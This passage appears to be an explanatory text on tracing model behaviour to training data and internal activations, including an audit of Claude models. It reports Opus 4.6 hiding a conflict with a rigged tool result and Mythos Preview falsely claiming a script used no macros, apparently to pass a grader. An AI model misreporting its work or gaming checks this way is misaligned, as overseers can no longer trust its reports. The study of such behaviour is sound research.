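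A single output is often a poor starting point for tracing a general behaviour, because it also contains irrelevant details. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model response that encourages violent revenge but also mentions identity checks and free speech laws. An ordinary influence function returned training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Their method, which uses a direction in the model's activations instead of the response, returned examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

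The method measures how strongly the activation a(x) points in a chosen direction v:

f(x) = v · a(x)

This replaces the output measure in the influence function and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The direction can come from a simple classifier or a learned feature. In the main experiments, it represents an "evil" manner of responding.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths. Earlier work had shown that training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model then rated how evil the new model's responses were, from 0 to 100.

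For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence predicted the effects of removing training examples better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, the model's evil rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

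The formula also leads to methods that need much less compute. Replacing the Hessian and the network's remaining derivatives with the identity matrix leaves v · ∇ₐL(z), which measures whether learning from an example would push the activation along v. Projection Difference approximates this by comparing the activations for the example's answer with those for the model's own answer. Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer and computes v · a(z).

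| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The first two times don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

Vector Filter did best in a test on OASST1, a collection of real conversations for training assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil rating of 0.8.

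That makes Vector Filter a useful filter but a weak explanation of what the model learned. It measures whether an example already resembles the trait, but doesn't estimate what training on that example would change. A wrong answer to a school maths problem doesn't look evil, and on the dataset of such answers Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Concept Influence did better there because it estimates the effect of training.

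### Russian replies to English prompts

Both of those methods start from a unit or direction that researchers have already chosen. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers started with only the observation that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations on such prompts. On a prompt that led to a Russian reply, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was a native Russian speaker writing in English. The prompt's mention of vodka probably doesn't explain this, since references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

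They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began to use it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. A verbaliser that merely tended to invent references to foreign languages wouldn't produce this pattern.

The model seemed to infer a user's "real" language from very little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that its fine-tuning data paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. They later found such examples.

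Finding the faulty examples supports the explanation better than a second reading of the activations would have, because the examples exist independently of the verbaliser, whose descriptions can be false. The hypothesis was also specific enough to fail, which matters because a large dataset contains many oddities that could seem relevant after the fact. But finding the examples doesn't measure how much they contributed to the switching. A stronger test would be to correct them, retrain the model and check whether the switching stops. The evidence also doesn't establish that the model held a belief, since an activation that merely prepared it for Russian text could produce similar descriptions.

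### A tool result that the model ignored

Another case from the same audit is closer to "Kampala [1]", because the model misreported where its answer came from. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

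The activation descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later used that answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both its own number and the tool's, but more strongly to its own.

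The two methods could have disagreed, because the verbaliser summarises one activation at a time while the graph estimates how features affect the answer. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that Opus relied on its own calculation. The evidence about its intentions is weaker. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported number, so the researchers conclude that Opus registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

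They also describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. Anyone can confirm from the script that the line is false, but the claim that Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader rests on the activation descriptions.

### Three results for "Kampala [1]"

In a hypothetical study of Llama's answer, a researcher deletes the document, patches the activation at "Uganda" in the question, and asks the model for its source.

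| Result | What it supports | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document, the model still answers "Kampala" | Memory is enough for the answer | Whether the model read the document when it was there |
| The patch removes "[1]" but not "Kampala" | The citation depends on that activation | Whether the answer depends on the document by another route |
| The model says it took the answer from Document 1 | The model will write that sentence in this conversation | Whether it would write anything else if it had remembered the answer |

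These results fit at least two explanations. The model may have produced "Kampala" from memory, matched "Uganda" with the document, added a citation and then made up a source. Or it may have taken "Kampala" from the document, cited the document because the country matched, and reported its source accurately. In that case, the model used memory only as a backup after the researcher deleted the document.

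If the patch comes from a run with a document about Kenya, as in van Dort and Heuss's experiment, the result does little to explain the answer, because the model writes "Kampala" in both runs. It would be better to patch from a run in which a false document leads the model to answer "Nairobi". If patching the activations at that document's tokens changed "Kampala" to "Nairobi", that would at least show that the answer is sensitive to the text in that position.

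For a fuller comparison, the researcher could also disable the model's memory of Uganda's capital. They could look for the units the model uses to recall it when there is no document, set those units to their average activations, and repeat the original question. The percentages below are invented probabilities of "Kampala".

| | Document present | Document deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Memory intact | 99% | 96% |
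| Memory disabled | 95% | 5% |

The 5% shows that disabling the memory worked. The researcher should also check that the model can still read an unfamiliar name from a document, because disabling the memory may have damaged reading too. If it can, the 95% shows that the document alone is enough, and the 96% shows that memory alone is enough.

Shapley values divide the credit between the document and the model's memory by averaging what each adds with and without the other. In log-odds, the four probabilities are about 4.6, 3.2, 2.9 and −2.9. The document adds 1.4 when memory is intact and 5.8 when it isn't, an average of 3.6. Memory adds 1.7 with the document and 6.1 without it, an average of 3.9. These nearly equal scores summarize the sources' effects across all four conditions. They don't show how much the model relied on each source in the ordinary run, where it might have used both or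 mostly one.

Other results would support a simpler conclusion. If the model had answered "Kampala" only 6% of the time with its memory disabled and the document present, the document would not have been enough, and the model's claim to have read the answer there would be doubtful. If it had answered "Kampala" only 6% of the time with its memory intact and the document deleted, it would have needed the document and its claim would be true, though it might have made the same claim even if it had not needed the document.

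The researcher can test the model's report by changing the source of the answer without changing the text. For example, the researcher could block all attention to the document while the model processes the question and writes "Kampala", then restore it before asking where the answer came from. The conversation reads the same, but the answer can only have come from memory. If the model still names Document 1, its report is probably based on the text of the conversation. If it now says it remembered the answer, the report depends on something inside the model, although that could be a general sign that its processing was disturbed. To check for this, the researcher could block attention to an irrelevant sentence as a control.

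### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose a test is positive in 80% of cases where Llama read the answer in the document and 20% of cases where it didn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that Llama read it by 0.8/0.2 = 4. How much a positive result from a second test adds depends on whether the two tests tend to make the same mistakes.

| How the second test behaves | Both positive if Llama read it | Both positive if it didn't | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
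|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its errors are unrelated to the first test's | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 94% |
| It copies the first test half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 86% |
| It always gives the same result | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |

The error rates of real methods aren't known, but we can often see what the methods share. In the study by Kowal and colleagues, the scores from Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter were generally closer to each other than the scores from the last two were to those from ordinary influence functions. These three methods all use the same direction v, so if v represented rudeness instead of evil, they could all pick the same wrong examples. Retraining is a better check because the judge rates what a new model writes, without using v.

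Attribution graphs and interventions can also share assumptions. In the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, a change in Haiku's answer was therefore a more independent test of the graph than a change in another feature. Likewise, an explanation that Llama didn't need Document 1 adds no evidence to the deletion test if the explainer was trained on the results of deleting documents.

Two methods can also give different explanations without either being wrong. Deleting the document may show that it was unnecessary for the answer, while a circuit shows a head copying "Kampala" from it. Both would be true if the model could also have recalled the answer from memory.

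The citation mark "[1]" and the sentence "I took it from Document 1" may be the least independent pair of explanations, because the same model writes both and the mark is already in the conversation when the user asks for the source. A simple check is to delete the mark before asking, or to change it to "[2]" and add a second document about something else. If the model names Document 2 after the change, it is probably explaining the citation rather than how it found the answer.
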